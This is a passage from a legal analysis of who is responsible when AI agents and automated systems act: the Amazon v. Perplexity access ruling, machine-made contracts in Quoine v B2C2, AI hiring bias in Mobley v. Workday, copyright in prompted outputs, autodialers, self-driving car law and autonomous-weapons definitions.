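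The judges ruled for Perplexity without recognizing any right to delegate tasks to an agent, a point some accounts of the case miss. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute had filed a friend-of-the-court brief, in which outsiders advise a court (ACLU, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026) says they argued that platforms should not be free to refuse an agent to which a user has delegated a task, and concludes that the court adopted this position.

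A more technical brief seems to have influenced the judges most. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and others, explained that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon's servers. EFF reports that the judges thought its brief described the system "most clearly". On the other side, the News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, accused Perplexity of misrepresenting the agent's identity to reach protected pages. This accusation doesn't help much with the question of access, because disguising a visitor is wrong only if the visitor had some duty to identify itself, and the most obvious source of that duty is the terms of service.

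### Architecture and autonomy

Suppose Perplexity moved the browser from the customer's laptop to a computer in its own data center. The customer would type the same request, the same model would choose the same clicks, and the same phone case would arrive. The agent would be as autonomous as before. But Perplexity's machines would now communicate directly with Amazon's, so the main fact the judges relied on would no longer be true.

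*Power Ventures* would then be the closest precedent, and a provider that ignored a cease-and-desist letter would face a serious risk of liability. It could still argue that the user was the visitor and had merely used a remote browser. *Cablevision* offers some support, because the judges didn't think it mattered that the video recorder was in the company's building. But that was a copyright case, and it would be hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's emphasis on which computers communicate.

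Perplexity has offered something closer to this arrangement. Amazon's complaint describes an earlier tool, "Buy with Pro", which allegedly placed orders in late 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. The customer wasn't logged in to Amazon, so it would be much harder to call the customer the visitor.

Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. If a company can escape liability by changing where the browser runs, the ruling is little guide to how independent an agent can be and still legally count as a tool. The CFAA is about entering computers, so it makes sense to ask whose computer made the connection, just as a trespass case depends on who crossed the boundary. But it would be a mistake to treat the decision as a general ruling that users are responsible for whatever their agents do.

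MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports a different objection from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group. The association contends that the decision creates "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, and that the judges failed to credit evidence of Perplexity's control. Goldman expresses a similar worry in comments added to McCarthy's post. He expects courts to look closely at what each provider does to help its users, and to hold a provider responsible once it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line".

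Goldman's example is *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, from 2007. He calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying up scarce tickets, and the brokers ran it. RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through internet addresses associated with it, which made the requests harder to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. The cases can be reconciled because Perplexity's servers don't relay requests to Amazon, but the outcome may depend heavily on that technical detail, which the customer never sees.

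The ruling is harder to apply to an agent that acts without a current request. The judges described an Assistant that starts looking for an item when a user tells it to. Suppose someone told an agent in March to keep the house supplied with coffee, and in June it opens Amazon on their laptop while they are asleep. The data follows the same route, so the user would presumably still be the one accessing Amazon. But the CFAA requires *intentional* access, and this user may never have thought about Amazon. The provider could also say it had no particular website in mind. Since a tool can't be the wrongdoer, it may be that nobody has intentionally accessed anything. A court could avoid this by finding the intent in the original instruction, but the judges gave no guidance on how specific that instruction would have to be.

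### What customers risk

The judges invoked lenity partly to protect customers, yet they also held that customers are the ones who access Amazon. If Amazon forbids agents, customers who use them may now be breaking its rules. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring computer-access claims against those customers, and the judges do not resolve this in their footnote on terms of service.

For most customers, the danger of a hacking charge is probably small. They have valid accounts, and *Power Ventures* held that violating a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. The Supreme Court narrowed the statute further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people who are entitled to information on a computer don't exceed their authorized access by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who sends an agent to Amazon is therefore more likely to lose the account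 or face a breach-of-contract claim than a hacking charge. The risk of a charge would grow if Amazon wrote to a particular customer withdrawing all permission to use the site and the customer sent the agent back anyway, because that would look more like what Power did.

A presumption of authorization for agents would address the question the judges avoided. A court would start by assuming that an agent may go wherever the user who sent it may go, and the website's owner would have to show why it should not. This would protect both users and providers, regardless of whose computer ran the browser. But it is unclear what should count as a good enough reason to exclude an agent. If a clear refusal is enough, the presumption adds little to *Power Ventures*. If the owner must prove that the agent is dangerous, courts will have to assess claims such as Amazon's warning about hijacked agents, and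 a store will have to admit agents until it can prove the danger.

Goldman sees a conflict here. If every website can set up legal barriers with a few lines of text, people may break the law through ordinary browsing. But Amazon had said clearly that it didn't want these visits, and website owners need the power to exclude hostile visitors, even though they will certainly overuse it.

### Back to the trial court

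On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which AI agents enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*) and that the judges had applied the wrong standard of review (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court refused on September 10, and the case returned to the trial court.

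Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 20 Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had just launched. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which the company thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse.

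The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that also relies on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers worked. The judges had limited their holding to the evidence before them, much of which concerned what those servers do. If Amazon can prove that the servers work differently, it may be able to revive the hacking claim as well.

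## How much the instruction must settle: contracts, hiring and authorship

The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide how much a shopper's request to Perplexity's Assistant settled, because the anti-hacking statute is about who enters a computer. Courts in other fields have had to address the content condition more directly, and how much an instruction must settle varies widely between those fields. A contract can bind a company even if nobody there chose the price or knew about the deal, while someone who writes a long, detailed prompt for a picture is usually not its author.

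These different standards may be consistent. It is fair to expect a business that profits from automatic ordering to stand by its orders. A copyright is an exclusive right against everyone else, so it makes sense to ask more of a person who claims one. Hiring law falls somewhere between the two, and there the content condition mostly helps decide who is responsible besides the employer.

### Contracts nobody read

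Section 14 of UETA, the model statute on electronic transactions, requires the instruction to settle very little. It provides that two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms that resulted. A person can also form a contract with a program, for instance by clicking a button that they have reason to know will complete a purchase.

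Under the section, a company's general decision to trade by machine takes the place of a decision about each trade. This matters because a contract needs parties who mean to agree, and a company whose computer accepts an order at three in the morning has no intention about that order. According to the drafters' comment, "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine".

In 1999, a carmaker that used ordering software had probably also decided how it would order. A person who tells an AI agent to restock the office kitchen has used the agent but has not programmed it. Use alone is probably enough, since many businesses already run programs that somebody else wrote, and the text of section 14 requires neither programming nor use. But a person can use an agent without having any view about the particular terms, and sometimes a court needs one. Section 14 establishes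 only that the machines can form a contract. Ordinary contract law governs the terms, and the comment is meant to leave the law of mistake unchanged as far as possible. It is harder to decide when a person can get out of a deal that the machines made.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

The leading case on this is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, an English company, traded on it with automated software. On April 19, 2017, B2C2's software sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the going rate, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin.

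The price resulted from a chain of accidents. Six days earlier, Quoine had changed some passwords without making the matching changes to the program that placed its own orders on the exchange. Quoine made around 98% of the exchange's market-making trades (standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active), so the list of open orders slowly emptied. The exchange's software then calculated from the thin list that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and it automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's. B2C2's software normally worked out its prices from other traders' orders. Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of the software, had foreseen that there might be too few of these orders, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether to keep it running.

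Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of the mistake. If the other party merely ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), which tried *Quoine*, contrasted it with an earlier case about a website that listed a $3,854 printer at $66. Before anyone corrected the price, 784 people ordered 4,086 printers. Some buyers sued to enforce their orders and lost because they had known the price was an error. In *Quoine*, nobody on either side knew about the trades until they were over.

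The trial judge therefore looked for an earlier state of mind. He wrote that the programs were deterministic and "do and only do what they have been programmed to do", and he compared them to a kitchen blender. The intention that counts with a blender is that of the cook who fills and starts it, but he thought that with trading software it must be that of the programmer, who made the software work as it did.

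A majority of the Court of Appeal agreed. It defined a deterministic algorithm as one that always produces the same output from the same input, so a court can trace the output back to the person who determined it. The majority extended the inquiry to the moment of contract, so that someone who learns of an error and leaves the program running to exploit it can't plead ignorance. It also accepted that "Programmers are not expected to be prophets", so Boonen did not need to have foreseen this particular accident. It would have been enough if he had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and had set out to take advantage.

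Boonen passed this test. He had first chosen a much higher fallback price and lowered it twice. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had never thought about customers with loans. B2C2 won its contract claim. The majority also held that the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. That was arguably enough to defeat the main version of the defense, so the findings about Boonen's state of mind were needed only for the version based on unconscionable conduct.

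### When nobody wrote the rule

This method works because Boonen had typed the number 10 into the code and could give evidence about why. Suppose B2C2 had instead told an AI agent to make money on the exchange without taking large risks, and the agent had decided to offer ether at 10 bitcoin. The model's developers trained it on huge amounts of data, wrote no rule about ether, and may never have heard of Quoine. B2C2's staff knew the exchange well but didn't choose the price. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on *Quoine*, uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the problem of deciding whose mental state counts in such a case. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could "be said to have a mind of its own", but he decided only the case in front of him.

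"Deterministic" is an imprecise word for the boundary, however, because the majority used it for two properties: giving the same output for the same input, and doing only what a programmer has laid down. The court's method depends on the second, because it requires a person who chose the rule. Boonen's software had both properties, but a system can have one without the other. If an engineer switches off the random element in a language model's choice of words, the model gives much the same answer to the same input every time, but no programmer has decided what that answer will be. The Datatron of 1956 composed with random numbers, but it followed rules that its programmers had written.

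The majority was also willing to consider the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", so part of its method can still apply to agents. A user who notices that an agent is exploiting a glitch and lets it continue would have the necessary knowledge. A user who told the agent to look for pricing errors and buy before the shop noticed probably would too.

The difficulty arises when an ordinary user gives an agent a general instruction and leaves. Suppose the printer buyers had each told an agent to find something cheap to resell, and each agent had found the $66 printer, recorded in its notes that the price was almost certainly an error, and ordered a hundred. No human would have known of the error. On the majority's approach, the seller would struggle to escape the contract, although it would have escaped easily if the buyers had done their own shopping. The majority had quoted a warning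 from two commentators, Low and Mik, against giving everyone who trades by algorithm immunity from the doctrine of mistake. It responded by looking to the programmer, but much of that immunity returns if no programmer chose the rule.

A court could treat the agent's notes as its user's knowledge, much as the law often treats what an employee learns at work as known to the employer. Quoine argued at trial that the algorithms should count as legal agents, but the judge declined to define the relationship between computers and the people who control them. In the United States, the Restatement's rule that a program cannot be a legal agent would be an obstacle to this approach.

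Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, took a more promising approach in his dissent. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. The answer was easy here, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody suggested that B2C2 or any third party had relied on them to its detriment.

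The majority objected that the parties had chosen to trade by machine and had not bargained for a last look at the terms. This objection is strong in a fast market, where traders need to know that their trades will stand, but much weaker for an office manager's shopping agent. Harsimar Dhanoa, who has written about mistake in machine-made contracts, thinks the Singapore courts reached the correct result. Mance's test may still prove more useful for AI agents than the majority's test, because it works equally well whether a programmer wrote the rule or a model learned it.

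### Rejected within the hour

In 2023 Derek Mobley, who is Black and over forty and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software, and that all of them turned him down. He applied for one customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

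Federal discrimination statutes apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let *Mobley v. Workday* go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). According to the complaint, the employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of deciding whom to reject. Lin distinguished software that implements employers' criteria "in a rote way" from software that participates in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, which is what Mobley alleged.

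So in hiring, failing the content condition can create liability. The less the employer's criteria settle, the more it looks as if the employer has handed the decision to the vendor. The legal agent is Workday, the company, rather than its program, so the ruling doesn't conflict with the Restatement. Employers cannot escape liability by delegating, so the vendor becomes an additional defendant rather than a replacement for them.

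Lin also refused to distinguish between software and a person in an office reading résumés. She called that distinction "artificial" and warned that it could gut discrimination law, because employers could buy software to do what a human contractor may not. The judges in *Cablevision* had treated a similar difference as important, because the copy shop's employee decides to make a copy and the video recorder doesn't. The rulings apply different statutes, but they show that the absence of a human decision can help the provider in one field of law and make no difference in another.

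"Rote" can mislead here. At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor whose tool automatically screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, when the vendor knows this and the employers don't. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about it to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agency liability, Lin concluded, nobody would be liable. But the tool in her example follows a single fixed rule, as mechanically as Boonen's program did. A 1982 case that she relied on also involved a rote process, in which a company that administered retirement benefits used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. In both examples, what mattered was that the employer had not set the criteria. A vendor's defense therefore has to show that its customers made the choices, not just that its software is simple.

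A trained model may apply a rule that nobody chose. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on June 22, 2026, Lin allowed a claim that the software rejects people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. Perhaps no one at Workday or at any employer decided to penalize gaps, and a model learned to do it from records of past hiring. A court using the *Quoine* method would then have no programmer to question. Discrimination law works better here because some of Mobley's claims are for disparate impact, where a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. Those claims don't require proof that anyone intended the result.

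No court has yet found that Workday discriminated or that it acted as an agent. In 2024, Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination statute gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order of March 6 had little effect.

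In June, Lin mostly rejected Workday's attempt to dismiss the latest amendments to the complaint. She held that California law can protect applicants in other states and countries because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". If Workday is right, the agency theory may fail. That depends on evidence about how much of the decision each employer's criteria settled, and Lin has not yet ruled on that question.

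### A cat in a robe

Copyright law sets the strictest requirement for how much an instruction must settle. In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office announced its conclusion that copyright can protect the output of generative AI only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). Merely providing prompts is not enough, but creatively modifying or arranging the output can be, as can putting one's own work into the system if it remains perceptible in the output.

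The Office's reason was control, and it tested the idea with a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. The image contained the requested elements, but according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the prompt had not specified the cat's breed, coloring, pose or expression, the clothes under the robe, or the human hand that also appeared. The Office rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes a difference. The Munich court in the Suno case, by contrast, suggested that changing a prompt step by step might shift responsibility for the output to the user.

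Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI Generated Works* explains that the Office compared a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. A client who doesn't influence how the artist carries out the instructions has contributed only ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, however detailed the instructions are. In agency law, a vague instruction can be enough to bind the client. A client who tells an agent to buy "a suitable painting" may have to pay for whatever reasonable choice the agent makes, while a client who gives a painter three pages of instructions may still not be the author.

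One objection is that a wildlife photographer doesn't control the bird's pose or expression either, and is still the author of the photograph. The usual answer is that the photographer chooses the angle, framing and moment, and so determines how the picture shows the bird. But some users of image generators make hundreds of attempts and choose carefully among them, and it isn't obvious that choosing the best of 300 images takes less creative judgment than choosing the best of 300 frames. The Office's position is an opinion that courts are free to reject, and it applies only to the technology of its time. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the Office's view that prompts alone do not give users enough control "given current generally available technology".

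In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the courts considered whether the machine itself can be the author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", and named as its author the Creativity Machine, a program he had built. He told the Copyright Office that the program had made the picture autonomously. The Office refused to register it, a federal trial court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals did the same in March 2025. The appeal judges held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because the Act measures the length of protection by the author's life, and a machine has no lifespan in that sense.

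Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, because he had made and used the program. The judges refused to consider this because he had told the Office something different. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. *Thaler* establishes that a machine can't be an author but not how much a human must contribute, because Thaler had claimed to contribute nothing to the picture. If the Office is also right about prompts, a picture made by prompting alone has no author.

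### If the user isn't the author, is the user an infringer?

This reasoning suggests a defense for a user whose output turns out to copy somebody else's work. If a prompt settles too little to earn the user a copyright, perhaps it also settles too little to make the user an infringer. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The author of an output is the person who controls its expression.
2. A prompt usually doesn't give its writer that control.
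3. Making an infringing copy requires the same control.
4. So a person who writes a prompt usually doesn't make the infringing copy.

The first two steps are roughly the Copyright Office's position. The third is wrong, because infringers usually didn't create the expression they copied, and a test that required authorship would excuse nearly all of them. Someone who photocopies a novel controls none of its expression but has still made a copy. The subscriber in *Cablevision* contributed nothing to the films but counted as the person who recorded them.

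The argument works better in reverse. Suppose a songwriter claims copyright in a generated song because of months of detailed steering, and the chorus turns out to belong to someone else. The songwriter can't easily turn around and say that the steering settled too little to make the copy. (This wouldn't apply if the songwriter had claimed only the lyrics and the model had supplied the tune.)

A more modest version of the defense is that, to make a copy, a person may not need to control the expression but perhaps does need to determine *which* work gets copied. A photocopier's user does this completely, and so did Cablevision's subscriber. This version fits the volitional-conduct rule that the court applied in *Cablevision*.

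Someone who asks for "a sad synth-pop ballad" and receives a close imitation of an existing song has not chosen which song to copy. The modest version of the defense is convincing here, and the provider, which chose the training data, looks much more like the maker of the copy. The provider may reply that it didn't choose this song for this user either. If a court accepted both arguments, nobody would have directly made the infringing copy, which is a good reason to reject at least one of them. The defense covers only making the copy. Releasing the song is a separate act, and a user who does so can't rely on not having known about the original.

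The defense is much weaker for a prompt written to obtain a particular protected work. The words "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" specify almost nothing about fur or lighting, so the user is far from being an author. But they identify the character about as well as a catalog number identifies a book. Under *Cablevision*, an American court would have good grounds to call this user the copier. The Munich court, however, held Suno responsible for songs that GEMA had sought just as deliberately. The American court might also hold the provider directly liable for the same copy, a possibility *Cablevision* left open.

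How much a prompt settles also depends on the model that receives it. "Chewbacca" produces Disney's character only because the model has learned what Chewbacca looks like. The same prompt would settle almost nothing in a model trained entirely on photographs of birds, and the result would not infringe any rights in *Star Wars*. The training files that Midjourney must hand over to the studios are therefore relevant to its users' responsibility as well as its own.

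## Acting without human intervention: calls, vehicles and weapons

Someone can write a detailed instruction in the evening and be asleep when a machine carries it out. In contract and copyright law, the outcome depends mostly on how much the instruction settled. Some other rules depend on whether a person is involved at the moment the machine acts, a test called the supervision condition. Regulators and legislatures have used it to define automatic telephone dialers, self-driving vehicles and autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what the person has to be doing.

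### The "Make Call" button

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally prohibits using an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, to call American mobile phones without consent. People who receive such calls can sue for $500 per call, and up to three times that if the caller broke the law knowingly. The Act defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and can dial them, with no mention of human involvement.

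The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, added that idea later. Johnson and Dvoretzky (2021), in *Brief in Opposition*, trace the history on behalf of Hilton Grand Vacations, which was defending its calls. In the 1990s the FCC said that speed dialing was not covered, because the numbers weren't random or sequential. By 2003 many marketers were using predictive dialers, which call a group of numbers at once and estimate how many employees will be free to talk to those who answer. The FCC decided that these were autodialers too, because their basic function was the same, "to dial numbers without human intervention". In 2015 it repeated this phrase but refused to confirm that a machine without that ability fell outside the definition. Hilton's lawyers had an obvious interest in making the FCC look confused, but the D.C. Circuit had also found its position contradictory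 and set it aside in 2018.

Hilton had meanwhile designed its telephone sales around the FCC's phrase. It sold timeshares and discounted vacations to people who had stayed at Hilton hotels, and it divided the work between employees who started the calls and salespeople who talked to the customers. Employees who started calls saw on a screen the next customer's name and phone number, how many salespeople were available, and how many customers were on hold. When the employee clicked a "Make Call" button, a server dialed the number. If the customer answered, the system transferred the call to a salesperson.

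Melanie Glasser sued over these calls and lost. In *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit ruled against her because the equipment did not use randomly or sequentially generated numbers and because it required human intervention (summarized in Justia, *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations Co., LLC*, 2020). "An employee's choice initiates every call," the court wrote. One of the three judges disagreed with the first reason but accepted the second.

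Glasser argued that the employees' part was too trivial to matter. The court replied that the system needed a person "to do everything except press the numbers on a phone". This exaggerates the employee's role, because by Hilton's own account the software showed the employee whom to call next, and somebody else handled the conversation. The employee did have some control over the pace, and could wait before clicking if they saw six customers on hold. A predictive dialer uses an algorithm to make roughly the same decision. But Hilton's lawyers openly explained that a business could comply with the FCC's view by using "more expensive, less efficient equipment" that required human intervention, and that Hilton had done this.

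Two years earlier, in *Marks v. Crunch San Diego*, the Ninth Circuit had considered a gym's marketing texts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Split Among Federal Appellate Courts on Autodialer Definition Deepens* (2020), the court held that a system could still be an autodialer even if people picked the numbers, loaded them, wrote the message and scheduled its transmission. Hilton's lawyers argued that the two decisions were consistent because human intervention counts only if it is part of the dialing. Both courts agreed that merely switching on the machine isn't enough human intervention, so satisfying the activation condition doesn't satisfy this test.

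Even if the decisions are consistent, they show a weakness in the test. People using a system like the gym's decide who receives a message, what it says and when it goes out, but nobody acts when it is sent. Hilton's employees decided almost none of this but clicked to place each call. The test could therefore count a click that adds no judgment as human intervention, but not earlier decisions that took much more thought. If Hilton had replaced these employees with a program that clicked at the same speed, its system would have become automatic without customers noticing any difference.

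The Eleventh Circuit's own analogy also makes it hard to tell how many calls one command can start before the dialing counts as automatic. Manatt's *Circuit Split Continues* quotes the court as saying that nobody would think a smartphone had dialed automatically when its owner told it to call a stored contact "(or several contacts)". With several contacts, one command starts more than one call, so the owner no longer makes a choice before each of them. A marketer who selects 50,000 contacts and presses "send" has also told a device to contact people on a stored list.

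### "All devices require some human intervention"

The Supreme Court avoided this problem in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) by choosing a different criterion. Noah Duguid had received texts from Facebook about attempts to log in to an account, although he had never had one. Facebook's system sent such texts to numbers in its database. All nine justices ruled for Facebook. The Court held that an autodialer must have the capacity to use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers it calls, as Romoser (2021) reports in *Court says Facebook did not violate anti-spam law*. Facebook's system was therefore not an autodialer, even though it sent the texts automatically.

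Duguid wanted the definition to cover any device that could store numbers and dial them automatically. That seemed to include every smartphone, so he argued that ordinary phones fell outside it because they rely on human intervention. Justice Sotomayor answered in a footnote that "all devices require some human intervention", a passage that the law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) highlights. One of her examples was a person commanding a computer program to produce and dial numbers at random. Congress had this kind of machine in mind in 1991, and it too starts on a human command. The Court declined to decide "how much automation is too much".

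The number-generator criterion is much easier to apply, since an expert can examine the equipment for a number generator. However, it has little to do with what annoys people about unwanted calls. Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, describes the technology it covers as obsolescent. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2022) later confirmed how narrow the criterion is, holding that a system isn't an autodialer merely because it stores ready-made lists of numbers in order.

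Human intervention still came up after *Duguid*. A December note by Troutman Pepper (2021) describes a California case about Textedly, a texting platform whose customers upload a list of numbers, draft a message, schedule it and activate the transmission. According to the note, these steps had "all of the hallmarks of human intervention" on which courts had earlier relied. The Ninth Circuit had found almost the same steps insufficient in *Marks*.

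Sales calls made by an AI agent may be legally restricted whichever test applies. The 1991 Act separately restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, regardless of who or what dialed, and the FCC ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices are artificial.

### A car that obeys

The April 2021 edition of J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, lists "autonomous" among the terms it avoids (SAE International, 2021). SAE, a professional association of engineers, avoids the word even for Level 5 systems, which can drive anywhere and in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage.

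It gives two reasons. First, a car may depend on outside communication for important functions, such as collecting data, in which case "cooperative" would be more accurate than "autonomous". Second, autonomy in law means self-governance, and even the most advanced driving systems don't govern themselves. They run on algorithms and "otherwise obey the commands of users".

That is command dependence, stated by engineers about a machine that needs no supervision. The commands in question are few. A Level 5 user enters a destination and can then sleep for the whole trip, while the system chooses the lane, the speed and the moment to brake. J3016 treats all of this as the "dynamic driving task" and leaves out what it calls strategic functions, such as deciding when and where to go. By this account the car is obedient because people keep the strategic decisions. (The obedience has limits. At Levels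 4 and 5 the system may delay a user's request to disengage, for instance until the car has stopped somewhere safe.)

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses the word that SAE avoids. Under section 1(5), a vehicle travels "autonomously" if it meets two conditions:

- equipment of the vehicle, not an individual, is controlling it; and
- no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving".

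Entering a destination doesn't count as control, because section 1(6) limits the word to control of the vehicle's motion. SAE had advised against using "control" without qualifying it, partly because saying that a driver lacks control can wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the car. The Act and the standard could therefore agree on every fact about a trip and still differ on whether the car was autonomous. SAE won't call the car autonomous, because the passenger chose to go to Leeds, even though the car did the driving. Under the Act, the car travels autonomously because no person was driving or watching.

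Read literally, the monitoring condition in section 1(5) can make a car's autonomy depend on whether a passenger is watching the road. Suppose a nervous passenger sits behind the wheel of a fully capable car, watching the road and ready to take over. On the literal reading, the car is not traveling autonomously, but it would be if the passenger fell asleep. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), avoid this result by describing a vehicle that drives without *the need* for an individual to control or monitor it. This is probably the better reading for deciding whether to authorize a vehicle, because the Act's self-driving test concerns what the vehicle's features are designed to do and can do, not how one passenger behaves.

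J3016 similarly defines the levels in terms of roles. At Level 3, the system drives but a person must be ready to take over when asked. According to the 2021 edition, a Level 3 user who falls asleep still has that role, and the car does not move up to Level 4. The September 2026 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, keeps this approach. Its new short descriptions of Levels 1 and 2 state that "continual driver supervision" is necessary, and it treats someone who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control as still the driver.

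A manufacturer assigns a J3016 level to express what it intends the system to do, and the 2021 edition states that no complete set of tests could verify the level. The UK government can't rely on intentions alone, because its classification has legal consequences. A vehicle must also be capable of traveling safely and legally before the government can authorize it as self-driving.

Authorization changes who is responsible for how a vehicle is driven. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorized feature is engaged. Under section 47, with some exceptions, this person commits no offense arising from the way the vehicle is driven. For example, a user-in-charge who told the car where to go is not guilty of speeding if it breaks the limit on the way.

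This is almost the opposite of the attribution rule, under which the act belongs to whoever gave the instruction. It makes sense here because the instruction to go to Leeds did not specify the speed, and because the Act is meant to let the user stop watching the road, so it would be unreasonable to prosecute them for what they missed. These provisions were not yet in force when the law firm SHMA reviewed the Act in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

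### Who picks the target

The US Department of Defense first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The phrase "once activated" implies that a person starts the weapon, so a weapon can be autonomous even if a person activates it.

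The Directive's definition also expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided they could select and engage targets without further input. A ship's defensive gun that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it is therefore autonomous under the Directive, even if a sailor is watching the screen, ready to stop it. A car with an equally attentive person on board would not be traveling autonomously under the words of the UK Act. The Directive excludes only weapons that need an operator's input to select their targets, not those that merely allow it.

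The Directive classes some weapons that steer themselves as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is designed to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This category can include a "fire and forget" missile, which finds its own way to the target after launch. A person has to choose the missile's target but not its path, so the Directive combines the supervision condition with part of the content condition.

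How that definition applies depends largely on the word "specific". An operator who marks three tanks on a screen has clearly selected a group. If the operator instead orders a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley over the next six hours, the operator has described a group, but the drone will decide which objects belong to it. That drone looks autonomous, though a commander could argue that "the tanks in that valley" is specific enough.

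The Directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The label matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks don't need this special review. People who authorize or operate an autonomous weapon remain responsible for using it with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The fact that the weapon chose the target doesn't give an American commander immunity comparable to that of a British motorist, who may escape prosecution because the car was driving itself.

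### A stricter meaning of autonomy

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), which defines basic terms in artificial intelligence, sets a much higher threshold than the UK Act or the Directive. It classifies a system as autonomous only if the system can modify its intended domain of use or its goal "without external intervention, control or oversight". A system that works without human intervention under specified conditions is classified as automated. On a scale modeled partly on the driving levels, the standard places autonomy one step above full automation.

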